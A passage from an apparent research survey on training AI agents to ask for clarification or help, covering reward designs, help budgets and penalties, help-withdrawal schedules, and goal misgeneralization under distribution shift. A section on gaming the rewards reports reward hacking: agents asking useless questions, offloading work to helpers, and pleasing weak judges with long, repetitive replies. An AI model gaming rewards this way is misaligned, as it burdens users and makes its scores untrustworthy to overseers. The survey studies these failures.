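Rewarding only the final answer barely taught the model to ask, and most of the change came from the ambiguity bonus. Rewarding information gain mainly improved the questions and had less effect on whether the model asked. One reason is that CIGAsk compares each question's gain with those of other questions on the same task, so a question that is less informative than the rest counts against the model even if it helps a little.

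When the model being trained, rather than the frozen copy, scored the questions, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 0.607. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward kept shifting as the model changed.

With the same rewards, Gemma-2-9B asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. With PACIFIC's mix of ambiguous and clear requests, about 17% of its questions would be unnecessary, compared with 61% for Qwen. The choice of model can matter as much as the reward, but each result comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

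On two sets of trivia-style questions that it hadn't trained on, the Qwen version of CIGAsk asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions and answered about as well as the original model. Most of these questions need no clarification, so the test shows that the model doesn't ask about everything, but not that it notices new kinds of ambiguity.

The method needs a known correct answer and a label for every request. InfoPO, a method from Kong and colleagues, needs neither. It rewards a question by how much the user's reply changes the probability of the agent's next action, and gives this reward the most weight when all the attempts at a task have the same outcome. It did 14% to 16% better than other methods based on GRPO. But a reply can change the next action without helping. If an agent asks whether to call a file "report" or "summary", the answer determines what it types next,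 though the user may not care. Kong and colleagues found that high scores mostly went to relevant steps, and the reward for finishing the task should also limit the problem.

### A model as the judge of questions

The simplest approach is to ask another language model whether a question is good. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, do this for an assistant that books hotels, trains, restaurants and taxis. The reward is

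R = format (0 or 1) + quality (0 or 1).

The model earns the format point by marking off its reasoning and its question in the right order, with partial credit if one is missing. Claude Sonnet 4 awards the quality point after checking whether the question is relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and helpful for the task. If there is no question, the quality score is 0.

A properly formatted reply therefore earns 1 with a poor question, 2 with a good question, and less than 1 with no question. Asking always earns a higher reward than not asking, even if the user has already given every detail. In the terms used for HiL-Bench, the threshold is 0%.

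Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,000 synthetic dialogues, all containing ambiguities that the assistant resolved by asking. They then tested it with simulated users, five times per method:

| Method | Bookings completed | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the dialogues | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Training on good and bad pairs | 45.7% | 5.9 |
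| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 44.1% | 6.3 |

SpeakRL nearly doubled the success rate with a reward that doesn't measure whether the booking was completed. The conversations also got shorter, so the model can't have been asking endless questions. But a method without a judge did about as well, with a difference of 0.4 points, far smaller than the variation between runs. It trained on pairs of dialogues with the same goal, one where the assistant asked and succeeded and one where it didn't ask and failed. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the dialogues.

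The test also closely resembled the training, since both used user goals from the same part of a public collection of dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training dialogues, played the user and judged the questions, so the model may have partly learned to ask questions that Claude rates highly. During training, its questions grew much longer, from about 10 tokens (words or parts of words), and its reasoning began to include plans to confirm the user's travel details "to avoid any mix-ups". Acikgoz and colleagues see this as more careful thinking, but a model that had learned to ask every time would write much the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalize unneeded questions and that this could encourage long or repetitive ones.

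Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, compared a judge directly with an information reward. Their reward is the increase in the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent, using only retail tasks, and then also tested it on airline tasks:

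| Reward in training | Retail success | Airline success | Clarifying turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The two rewards did equally well on retail tasks, but the model trained with a judge asked questions more than twice as often and made the agent worse on airline tasks. One would expect this if the model had learned to write questions that look good to the judge.

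However, there were only 50 airline tasks, and another of the paper's results suggests that the scores are noisy. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the probability after the user's reply, without subtracting the probability before it. As they describe their method, it compares questions asked at the same point in the same conversation, where the earlier probability is identical, so subtracting it shouldn't affect training. Yet success on airline tasks fell to 10.0% without the subtraction. If two nearly identical rewards can lead to success rates 7 points apart, the 9-point gap between the judge and information gain is only suggestive.

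### How agents could game the rewards

Training finds whatever earns the most reward, which may not be what the designers wanted. An agent might ask safe questions that achieve nothing, get the helper to do its work, or learn to please the particular program that plays the user or scores the questions. The rewards differ in how well they prevent this:

| Method | Safe but useless question | Getting the helper to do the work | Pleasing the program |
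|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Loses 0.1 | Helper can't do it | Phrasing that the helper accepts |
| PPP | Loses 0.1 if the user can't answer | Loses 0.5 | Questions that the simulated user calls easy |
| CIGAsk | Adds little information, and loses 0.3 on a clear request | Would pay well if the user gave the answer | Depends on the user's replies |
| SpeakRL | Earns at least 1 | No set penalty | Earns the quality point |

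The rewards that rely most on known facts about a task are the hardest to game, but they work on the fewest tasks. HiL-Bench's reward requires a list of planted blockers, and CIGAsk's requires correct answers and ambiguity labels. SpeakRL's judge, by contrast, could score a question in almost any conversation.

Agents are rewarded for useless questions if the simulated user is too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that when the user revealed the goal in reply to a generic question, the model learned to ask generic questions instead of specific ones. Rewarding information gain didn't prevent this, because the reply was informative. They fixed the problem by training with a simulated user who reveals details only when the question is specific and relevant. CIGAsk's simulated user similarly pushes back on vague questions, gives one detail at a time and keeps each reply under 20 words.

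The same rules stop CIGAsk's model from handing the whole task to the user. The most informative question it could ask is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", because a user who knew the figure would raise the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1 by stating it. The simulated user isn't allowed to give any figures, so this question doesn't get the answer. But the protection comes from the simulated user's instructions, not the reward, and would disappear if the model trained with a person who knew the answer and was willing to give it.

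PPP is the only one of the four methods that explicitly penalizes the agent for making the user do the work, and the penalty seems necessary. When Sun and colleagues removed the effort reward, which includes this penalty, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions during training. They describe this agent as lazy. With the effort reward, medium-effort questions first became more common and then declined, while high-effort ones stayed rare.

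Still, the simulated user determines what counts as effort. In a study with 33 people who had programming experience, the PPP agent asked more low-effort and more high-effort questions than the untrained model or GPT-5. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to the difference between simulated and real effort. Participants preferred the PPP agent to the untrained model overall, but some complained that it asked too many questions or overly general ones.

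A weak judge is easier to game. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write realistic conversation, using a 3-billion-parameter model to judge their replies. The models learned to get high scores with very long replies, repetition and unnecessary clarifying questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found other tricks. The same tricks worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, but it was too expensive to use in training.

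A weak simulated user may also answer a good question wrongly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, only one of the eight replies they checked matched what the user was supposed to mean. The information reward then penalized good questions, and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter simulated user, all eight replies matched, and the trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of ambiguous requests.

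After training PPP's agent with GPT-5-Nano as the user, Sun and colleagues replaced that user with four other models, a test that can show whether an agent has only learned to please one model. The agent's task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Its share of low-effort sessions ranged from 74.9% with GPT-4o to 89.5% with GPT-5, compared with 75.6% with GPT-5-Nano. The agent had therefore not simply learned GPT-5-Nano's habits, although all five models were from OpenAI.

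## How the cost and supply of help shift an agent between autonomy and deference

Designers choose how much to penalize an agent for asking a question, and a larger penalty makes the agent act alone more often. They can also set a help budget, which caps the number of requests on each task or on average. Finally, they can vary how often help is available in training, for example by providing a helper in only half of the practice runs or by gradually withdrawing the helper.

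### How a cost per request relates to a budget

Suppose one person supervises many robots and can answer an average of one request per ten tasks. The designer could look for the policy with the highest reward among those that ask no more often than that, or could subtract a penalty c from the reward for each request and have the robots maximize the result.

These two approaches lead to the same policies. Let R be a policy's average reward before any penalty for requests, N its average number of requests, and c the penalty per request. If a policy maximizes R − cN, no policy that makes the same number of requests or fewer can have a higher R, because its R − cN would be higher too. The maximizing policy is therefore also the best one under a limit equal to its own average number of requests.

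Every average budget also has a matching penalty per call, but the agent may need to choose at random between two policies. For example, the agent described earlier earns 0.60 with no calls, 0.65 with two and 0.90 with four. No penalty makes two calls its best choice, but at 0.075 per call, making no calls and making four are equally good, since 0.90 − 4 × 0.075 = 0.60. An agent that does each half the time averages two calls and earns 0.75 before the penalty. A strict limit of two calls on every task has no matching penalty, and the agent can earn only 0.65 under it.

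A penalty per request and a budget of requests also have different effects when the mix of tasks changes. Take the earlier easy and hard tasks, where the agent succeeds alone 97% and 30% of the time and with help 95% of the time, and suppose it can tell them apart. If 10% of tasks are hard, the agent asks for help on only the hard ones under either a penalty of 0.15 or a budget of one request per ten tasks. If half the tasks become hard, the agent with the penalty asks on half of them, five times as many as before, and succeeds on 96%. The agent with the budget can still ask on only 10%, and its success rate falls to 70%. A budget therefore suits a helper with no time to spare, and a penalty suits one whose time has a known value.

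### Using an agent at a different price

An agent trained with one penalty for asking for help may behave badly when the true penalty is different. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard and the agent can't tell which. With a penalty of 0.15 per request, always asking earns 0.80 and never asking earns about 0.70, so the agent learns to always ask. If the true penalty is 0.40 when the agent is in use, always asking earns only 0.55, but the agent will keep doing it.

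Training a new agent for each penalty on asking for help is expensive, as HULA's designers found with their penalty-based baseline. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model with many different penalties and states the current ones in its prompt. The model can answer directly, answer several interpretations at once, or ask what the user means. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has, for example, it could give the men's and women's totals or ask which team the user means. The reward is the answer's accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus one penalty for each clarifying question and another for each word of the final answer.

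In each training conversation, the program randomly sets the penalty for asking a question to 0, 2 or 20. After many conversations, it finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the possible meanings and trains the model on the best examples of that sequence. It averages across meanings so that a sequence doesn't score highly just because of a lucky guess.

After training, Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on 54.8% of a mixed set of ambiguous and clear trivia questions when the penalty for asking was 0, 42.7% when it was 2, and 18.3% when it was 20. At penalties not used in training, its request rate was between the rates for the neighboring penalties. Prompting alone was less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only prompted, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 23.6% at 0 to 49.6% at 20.

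The trained model was better at adjusting its overall rate than at choosing which questions to drop. When the price changed between 0 and 20, it made the right change on 45% of the questions where the best decision changed, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, the set of financial questions, these figures were 62% and 58%. Someone also has to supply the price, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring prices from users' behavior to later work.

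### Why a simple penalty can fail

In theory, raising the penalty moves an agent from one best trade-off to another. In practice, training may not find those policies. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, trained language-model agents to maximize

R − wU,

where R is the task reward, U is the number of times the agent involves the user, and w is the penalty. In their tasks, involving the user means submitting an answer for feedback. The agent can separately gather information from its environment without bothering the user.

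Yao and colleagues tried three values of the penalty weight w. Higher penalties reduced user involvement but also lowered task success. Some loss is normal because the agent gives up useful help, but they argue that the agents did worse than they needed to at a given level of involvement. They think the reward comes too rarely to guide learning. The penalty discourages submissions, but it doesn't teach the agent to gather information in other ways or to make better use of what it already has.

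PPP's effort penalties had a similar effect, removing many good questions along with the bad ones. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports the same problem with software tools. When its training signals only discouraged tool calls, the model made the fewest calls but was less accurate than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Signals that marked which questions needed a tool prevented this loss of accuracy.

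Yao and colleagues' remedy, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), sets w to zero. The model first trains on example sessions by GPT-4o, in which the agent keeps track of its hypotheses, revises them when the evidence contradicts them, and plans how to use its remaining turns. Reinforcement learning then penalizes the agent for involving the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. It also penalizes failures caused by using too much of the budget on thinking and too little on interacting.

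They compared BAO with UserRL, an earlier method for training such agents. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on Function-Gym, a set of tasks where fixed rules generate the feedback:

| Method | Solved with one submission | Solved with two | Solved within 15 turns | Actions that involve the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 24% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| BAO | 27% | 54% | 69% | 21% |
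| BAO without the example sessions | 24% | 37% | 47% | 25% |
| BAO without the penalties | 33% | 46% | 72% | 38% |

Each method's trade-off curve shows its success at each number of submissions allowed. BAO's curve is above UserRL's, but the gap is only about 3 points with one submission, and it grows to 13 with two and 17 when only the number of turns is limited.

The penalties cut the share of actions that involved the user from 38% to 21%, while final success fell by only about 3 points. In another task, Telepathy-Gym, the share fell from 53% to 19% and success rose from 56% to 66%. A penalty on a specific wasteful pattern can therefore do much less harm than a penalty on all user involvement. However, the share also falls if the agent takes more steps on its own, even if the user still has to check as many answers. The main results also don't include a simple penalty on a model trained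 on the same example sessions, so it is unclear how much of the original failure came from the penalty and how much from the model's lack of useful habits.

### Finding the price that fits a budget

A designer who wants an agent to make about one request per task doesn't know in advance what penalty per request will produce that rate. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate the penalty before training the final policy. Their agent, a 3-billion-parameter language model, does simulated household tasks, such as finding an object that someone may have moved. In the main tests, the helper is a better-trained version of the same model that takes over for one step per request.

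They start with a process reward model, which scores each stage of a task instead of only the final result. The model takes a description of the current situation and estimates p(s), the agent's chance of finishing the task. They train it on recorded attempts that succeeded or failed.

The estimates were good enough for deciding when an agent should give up on a task, but not when it should ask for help with a step. On the harder tasks, an agent that asked when p(s) was low succeeded 42.5% of the time with 1.0 requests per task, while one that asked at random succeeded 47.5% of the time with 1.1. That difference is only two of 40 test tasks, but recorded attempts show that an agent can take back control after the helper's step improves the situation, soon get stuck again, and have to ask again. A low chance of success doesn't show whether one step of help will make a lasting difference.

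Min and colleagues therefore also record what happens after each request. They run each of 1,000 training tasks 21 times, with help arriving at random on anywhere from none to all of the steps. They count how often each situation leads to each possible next one, with and without help. The counts go into a table, which a program uses to work out the best decisions at any trial price r. The agent should ask when

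Δp > r × ΔM.

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of success from asking now, and ΔM is the increase in the expected number of requests over the rest of the task. Suppose a stuck robot would make 1.5 more requests on average if it carried on, but only 0.3 more after getting help now. Counting the current request, ΔM is 1 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.2, so asking now lowers the expected number of requests as well as helping with the task. The paper's own formula first multiplies each expected number of requests by the chance of success, which doesn't obviously follow from the stated reward.

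The program then adds up the expected requests from the start of a task. If the total is over budget, it raises r, and if the total is under budget, it lowers r. This takes minutes and needs no further help. Finally, a language model learns to copy the table's decisions, so that it can also decide in situations the table doesn't contain. On the harder tasks, the results were:

| Policy | Success | Planned requests per task | Actual requests per task |
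|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 | 0 |
| High price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium price | 62.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Low price | 60.0% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 67.5% | – | 7.8 |

With the medium penalty for asking, the agent got most of the benefit of constant help with about an eighth of the requests. But with the low penalty it asked twice as often as planned, so an agent can exceed its help budget in use even when the plan meets it. The gap between planned and actual requests was much wider when the language model learned only from situations along the planned route. With the low penalty, that version averaged 5.9 requests on training tasks that left the route, compared with 0.8 in the plan.

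The method also requires a helper during training. Recording the 21 runs per task must have taken tens of thousands of helper actions, which is practical with a program but not with a person. However, the designer can reuse the records for every budget.

### Allowing more failures before asking

A simpler way to control an agent's independence is to set how many times it may fail before it asks for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) does this in Minecraft, with ten experienced players as the helpers. A step counts as failed if time runs out. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, and it asks for help once its consecutive failures exceed the limit.

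With a limit of three, help raised success on hard tasks from 10% to 82%. The players spent an average of 79 seconds helping on tasks that took about 21 minutes. Wang and colleagues then varied the limit on two tasks. When the agent had to craft a wooden sword, it succeeded every time with limits up to five. Crafting a stone pickaxe takes more steps, and success fell sharply with limits above three. They attribute the drop to the agent getting into situations it can't recover from, which is more likely in a long task.

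Repeated failure is a useful signal here because it often means the agent lacks a piece of knowledge. An agent that doesn't know mining stone requires a pickaxe will keep failing however often it tries. Failure was a much poorer signal for the robot arm in *Practice Is Not Free*.

On the pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the person's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Part of that drop may come from the agent spending longer on failed attempts, which lowers the share even if the person does the same amount of work. The person's time also fell, but it leveled off at about 50 to 60 seconds because someone still had to supply the missing knowledge.

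Wang and colleagues set the limit by hand, so the agent didn't learn when to ask. They trained only the language model that questions the player and turns the answers into a plan. Without this model, players had to read the agent's log and give advice directly. They spent 310 seconds on each hard task, and the success rate was 68%. Learning to ask better questions can therefore reduce the time a person spends on each request, which would justify asking more often.

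### Limiting questions in use

*Ask Less, Ask Better* tests limits of one, two or three questions per task on eight existing language models in customer-service tasks. The prompt states the limit, and the program refuses any further questions. The limit applies only when the models are in use, so the experiment shows how agents cope with a limit but not what they would learn from training under one.

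The study measures the burden on the user as an attention cost. Each question costs 1, plus up to 1 if it is hard to read and up to 1 if it was not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human annotators judged the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference. The averages across the models, compared with unlimited questions, were:

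| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The total reward understates how much the limits hurt, because the models earned much of it without asking anything. Limiting them to one question removed about half of the reward that asking had added.

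Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points of reward (out of 100) per unit of attention cost, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit is therefore better off with a limit of three than with none. This is the same link between budgets and prices, but measured on agents whose policies may be far from optimal.

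The best limit on questions also differed between models. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points per unit of attention cost when they could ask freely, while no other model gained more than 3.3. On telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. When three points were deducted per unit of attention cost, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. Giving a weak model a larger question budget helps little if it asks poor questions.

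Telling the models to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced attention cost by only 16%. Separately checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers worked better, reducing attention cost by a further 13% under the same limits with little loss of reward. But limits don't suit every task. In a research task where the user held between 2 and 20 missing clues, limits of one to eight questions cut attention cost by 15.6% and reward by 3.1 points. The lost reward outweighed the saving even when each unit of attention cost counted as three points of reward.

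### Withdrawing help during training

If the agent can't tell whether anyone will answer, the supply of help acts on its decisions much like a price. Let a be the chance of getting an answer, and suppose that an unanswered request leaves the agent to act alone. Asking then earns ah + (1 − a)p − c on average, so the agent should ask when

h − p > c/a.

Halving the chance of an answer has the same effect as doubling the penalty for asking. If there is no penalty, the agent should keep asking however rarely someone answers. If the agent can see whether help is available, it should follow the usual rule whenever help is available. The share of training runs with help then affects only how much practice the agent gets with and without it.

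Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EAPO*, ran a controlled test of different schedules for withdrawing help. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems and could consult a 32-billion-parameter model during training. At training step s, the expert's answer got through with probability 1/s, so always at the first step, one time in ten at the tenth, and one time in a hundred at the hundredth. The reward had no direct charge for asking, but each consultation used up a turn, and the number of turns also shrank during training. In the final tests, the model had to work alone:

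| Chance that the expert's answer gets through | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No expert in training | 59.2 |
| 2% at every step | 59.7 |
| 1/s² (faster withdrawal) | 59.8 |
| 1/√s (slower withdrawal) | 62.8 |
| 1/s | 64.1 |

Song and colleagues chose the 2% rate to match the total amount of help under the 1/s schedule, so the 4.4-point difference between the two comes from the timing of the help. If they matched the totals by adding up the probabilities, training lasted a little over 300 steps, and half the help under the 1/s schedule came in the first 13. The slower schedule would have allowed about five times as much help in total, yet it did about one point worse. Early help seems to be the most useful, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

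Studies of unrequested guidance also favor early help but differ on how to end it. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) got its best results on mathematics when the expert's influence fell gradually to zero instead of staying fixed. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), a network-defense agent reached its teacher's level in about 20 episodes, whether the teacher's influence faded or stopped abruptly. An agent without a teacher took 110 episodes to reach that level.

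Withdrawing help can teach an agent a skill, but it can't supply information the agent has no other way to get. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that use software tools to inspect images. Among questions that a tool could help with, it measured the share that the model could answer without the tool only if it had trained with it. When the image the model received still contained the necessary detail, this share peaked at about 19% and later fell to 14%. When the detail had been lost in shrinking the image, the share stayed at about 2%, no better than chance. For the same reason, the kitchen robot would still have to ask which bowl a person means, however much it had practiced with a helper.

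Withholding help can also make an agent worse at using it. In *MLToolBench* (2026), agents learned to develop machine-learning systems with the help of diagnostic tools. When each training run was missing a random 20% of these tools, the larger agent's success rate fell from 69.2% to 58% on familiar kinds of task and from 48% to 36% on unfamiliar ones. The smaller agent's rates fell by 2 and 5 points, respectively.

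*Teaching Agents to Ask for Help*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reduces the help available to an agent as it improves. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, learns to operate simulated web services. As long as more than 70% of its attempts contain badly formatted commands, it can consult GPT-5.1 in six of every eight runs. The number falls to four as errors decline, and to two once fewer than 40% of attempts contain them. The share of tasks completed rose from 5.5% to 44.5% over 29 training steps.

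This is weak evidence for the schedule. The figures come from the training runs themselves, and the expert had seen the code that checked the answers. The successful version also had new instructions and rewards, so the schedule may not explain the improvement. That version reached the schedule's last stage only at step 28, which left almost no time to test that stage. The project also reports inconsistent figures for training without an expert, with 22 completed tasks at the last step in one place and a peak of about 5 in another.

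The new rewards also encourage the agent to try before it asks, which is a drawback when it can't undo its mistakes. Completing a task alone earns 2.0, asking after an error and then succeeding earns 1.3, and asking first and then succeeding earns 0.8. A kitchen robot with these rewards would learn to put a bowl in the microwave before asking about it.

We can only predict how an agent would act if help returned after a designer had withdrawn it. By step 300 of the 1/s schedule, a request gets an answer about 0.3% of the time, so any small penalty for asking would teach the agent to stop. It would probably keep working alone even if a helper later answered every request. Song and colleagues removed the option to ask from their final tests, so they measured how well the model worked alone but not whether it still knew when to ask. Their schedule also lacks a signal showing whether help is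 available, like the one in the cautious agents' digit task. Such a signal should let an agent learn to work alone without forgetting how to ask.

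## Asking for help on tasks unlike those in training

An agent that asks for help sensibly in training may stop doing so when its tasks change. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the tasks in training and those in use. Suppose a kitchen robot trains in homes where every bowl is plastic. It learns to put bowls in the microwave and never has to ask about them. In a home with metal bowls it needs help, but it may be just as confident, because its training never taught it that the material matters. To recognize that it needs help, the robot has to rely on signals it learned in homes with only plastic bowls.

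Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because guarantees like KnowNo's assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration samples. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that these guarantees don't automatically hold when the distribution changes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish agents that lose their skills on new tasks from agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. They call the second failure "goal misgeneralization". An agent that has lost its skills may hesitate, which gives it a reason to ask for help, but an agent skillfully pursuing the wrong goal may not hesitate at all.

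### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right. When they moved it to random places, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor one goal over the other.

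The agent's estimates of its future reward did not indicate a problem. Across 950 images, they were highest at the end of the level and about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether asking for help would fix this. The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 random-coin levels per experiment. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move. The agent had never trained with the expert, and requests carried no penalty. The researchers compared methods by how often the agent reached the coin with each one at the same request rate.

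The simplest methods have the agent ask for help when it is uncertain about its next move. Its policy gives each possible move a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty: the highest probability, the highest score, the probability of the chosen move, the score of the chosen move, and how evenly the probabilities were spread. They set the thresholds for asking using the agent's values on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask when its highest probability was among the lowest 20% it had produced in training.

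A threshold that would have triggered a request for help on 20% of steps in training did so on very close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and other settings gave similar results. By these measures, the agent was about as confident with the coin moved as it had been in training.

All five measures still led to better results than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin mid-level. It may have become unsure only when the level failed to end as usual. A late request wastes some time in CoinRun, but a kitchen robot that asked this late could already have started a fire.

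### Why asking at random did better

Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect the misplaced coin directly, with an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to map the training data into as small a sphere as possible. A new observation is considered more unusual the further it falls from the center, and the agent asks for help when that distance passes a threshold. One version used the game image, and another used the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes from the image just before it chooses a move. The image version barely beat the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The version using internal features did clearly better.

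Neither version beat an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step. Asking at random did much better than all five uncertainty measures and about as well as anomaly detection.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because more of them came early. Suppose the coin is halfway through a 100-step level and the agent makes ten requests. If it makes all ten at the wall, the expert has no influence while the agent is passing the coin. If the agent instead asks on a random 10% of steps, the expert has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of controlling at least one of the ten steps before the coin. The better anomaly detector also spread its requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin, so it may have done well only because more of its requests came early.

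Asking at random is a useful baseline because it provides the same amount of help as the method being tested. A method that does no better gains nothing from choosing when to ask. Liu and colleagues' robot arm did better than random asking, but its tasks resembled the ones used for calibration.

### Policies trained on the new levels

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies on the random-coin levels themselves. At each step, these policies choose between the agent's move and the expert's. One takes the game image as input, and the other takes only the agent's internal features. In practice, designers rarely have the future tasks needed to train such policies. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

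They asked for help at different times:

| What the policy sees | Request rate with a coin visible | Request rate with no coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy that took the image as input consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that took the internal features as input seemed to ignore the coin and asked for help near ledges instead. Many coins in these levels were on ledges, so asking there works well even if the policy can't detect the coin's location.

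Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. In training, the agent could get every reward by moving right, so it never needed to track the coin. If so, no method that relies on those features could detect that the coin had moved. They conclude that reinforcement learning can discard information that doesn't immediately affect the reward, and that a method for deciding when to ask for help must suit the way the agent was trained.

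The inference is plausible but indirect. If a policy earns high rewards by asking for help near ledges, training will do little to make it use a faint trace of the coin, even if its features contain one. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained only with coins at the far right missed coins placed elsewhere less often than it would have if they had been invisible, so the coin seems to have influenced its moves somewhat. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the internal features whether a coin is visible.

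A missing coin can't fully explain this either, because the policy that saw only the internal features still did far better than random asking. Those features therefore contained useful information about when to ask. The uncertainty measures didn't capture that information, and the comparison policy could use it only because it had trained on the new levels.

### Nineteen kinds of change

The moved coin is a single change, chosen to cause trouble. YRC-Bench, the 19 sets of tasks built by Danesh and colleagues, covers a wider range. The name stands for "yield and request control", because the agent decides at every step whether it or an expert should act. In each set, the test tasks differ from the training tasks:

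| Tasks | Sets | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | 3 | Small grids, such as 5 by 5 | Larger grids, such as 8 by 8 |
| Video games | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| Simulated robot arm | 5 | Familiar shapes and colors | New shapes and colors |

The agent first masters the training tasks without help. It doesn't interact with the expert until the test, so it has to handle new tasks and a new helper at once. The experts are agents trained on the test tasks or, for the robot arm, programs written for each task.

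Each step of help lowers the agent's score by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If an expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and α is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 points per step of help. An agent that hands the whole task to the expert scores 10 − 5 = 5, while one that earns the same 10 points with ten steps of help scores 9. Danesh and colleagues test each policy at six values of α and combine the results, so a method has to work at both low and high penalties.

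The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. Three of the methods follow fixed rules, which are to always use the expert, never use the expert, or toss a coin at every step. Another asks for help at random at a tuned rate. Five use the agent's uncertainty about its next move, and seven use Deep SVDD with different inputs. The remaining seven are comparison policies like those in the CoinRun study, trained on the test tasks with the real expert.

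### A half-trained agent as the learner

Most of these methods need a threshold or a request rate, which the designer must choose without seeing the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test by having the fully trained agent help a weakened copy of itself on the training tasks. They then try a range of settings and keep the one that earns the most reward after penalties.

The copy gets half the usual training for the mazes and games, and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. The paper's main text instead describes limiting the number of training tasks. The copy must earn at most half of what the full agent earns on the training tasks, and at most five times what the full agent earns on the test tasks.

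The methods that chose their settings this way came first in 14 of the 19 sets of tasks. But to weaken the copy by the right amount, the designer must already know roughly how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues also left out several sets for which they could not make a suitable copy, and they saw that the simulation worked poorly in many of those. The favorable result therefore applies only where the test could be imitated well.

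A half-trained agent is also a poor stand-in for one with the wrong goal. It is clumsy and often unsure on the old tasks, while the CoinRun agent was skillful and confident as it ran past the coin. A threshold tuned on the half-trained agent would probably not have helped, because the CoinRun agent's uncertainty did not coincide with its mistakes. YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but tests it with harder levels instead of a moved coin. Even so, CoinRun was one of only two sets where choosing with the real test would have made a notable difference.

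### What limits the methods

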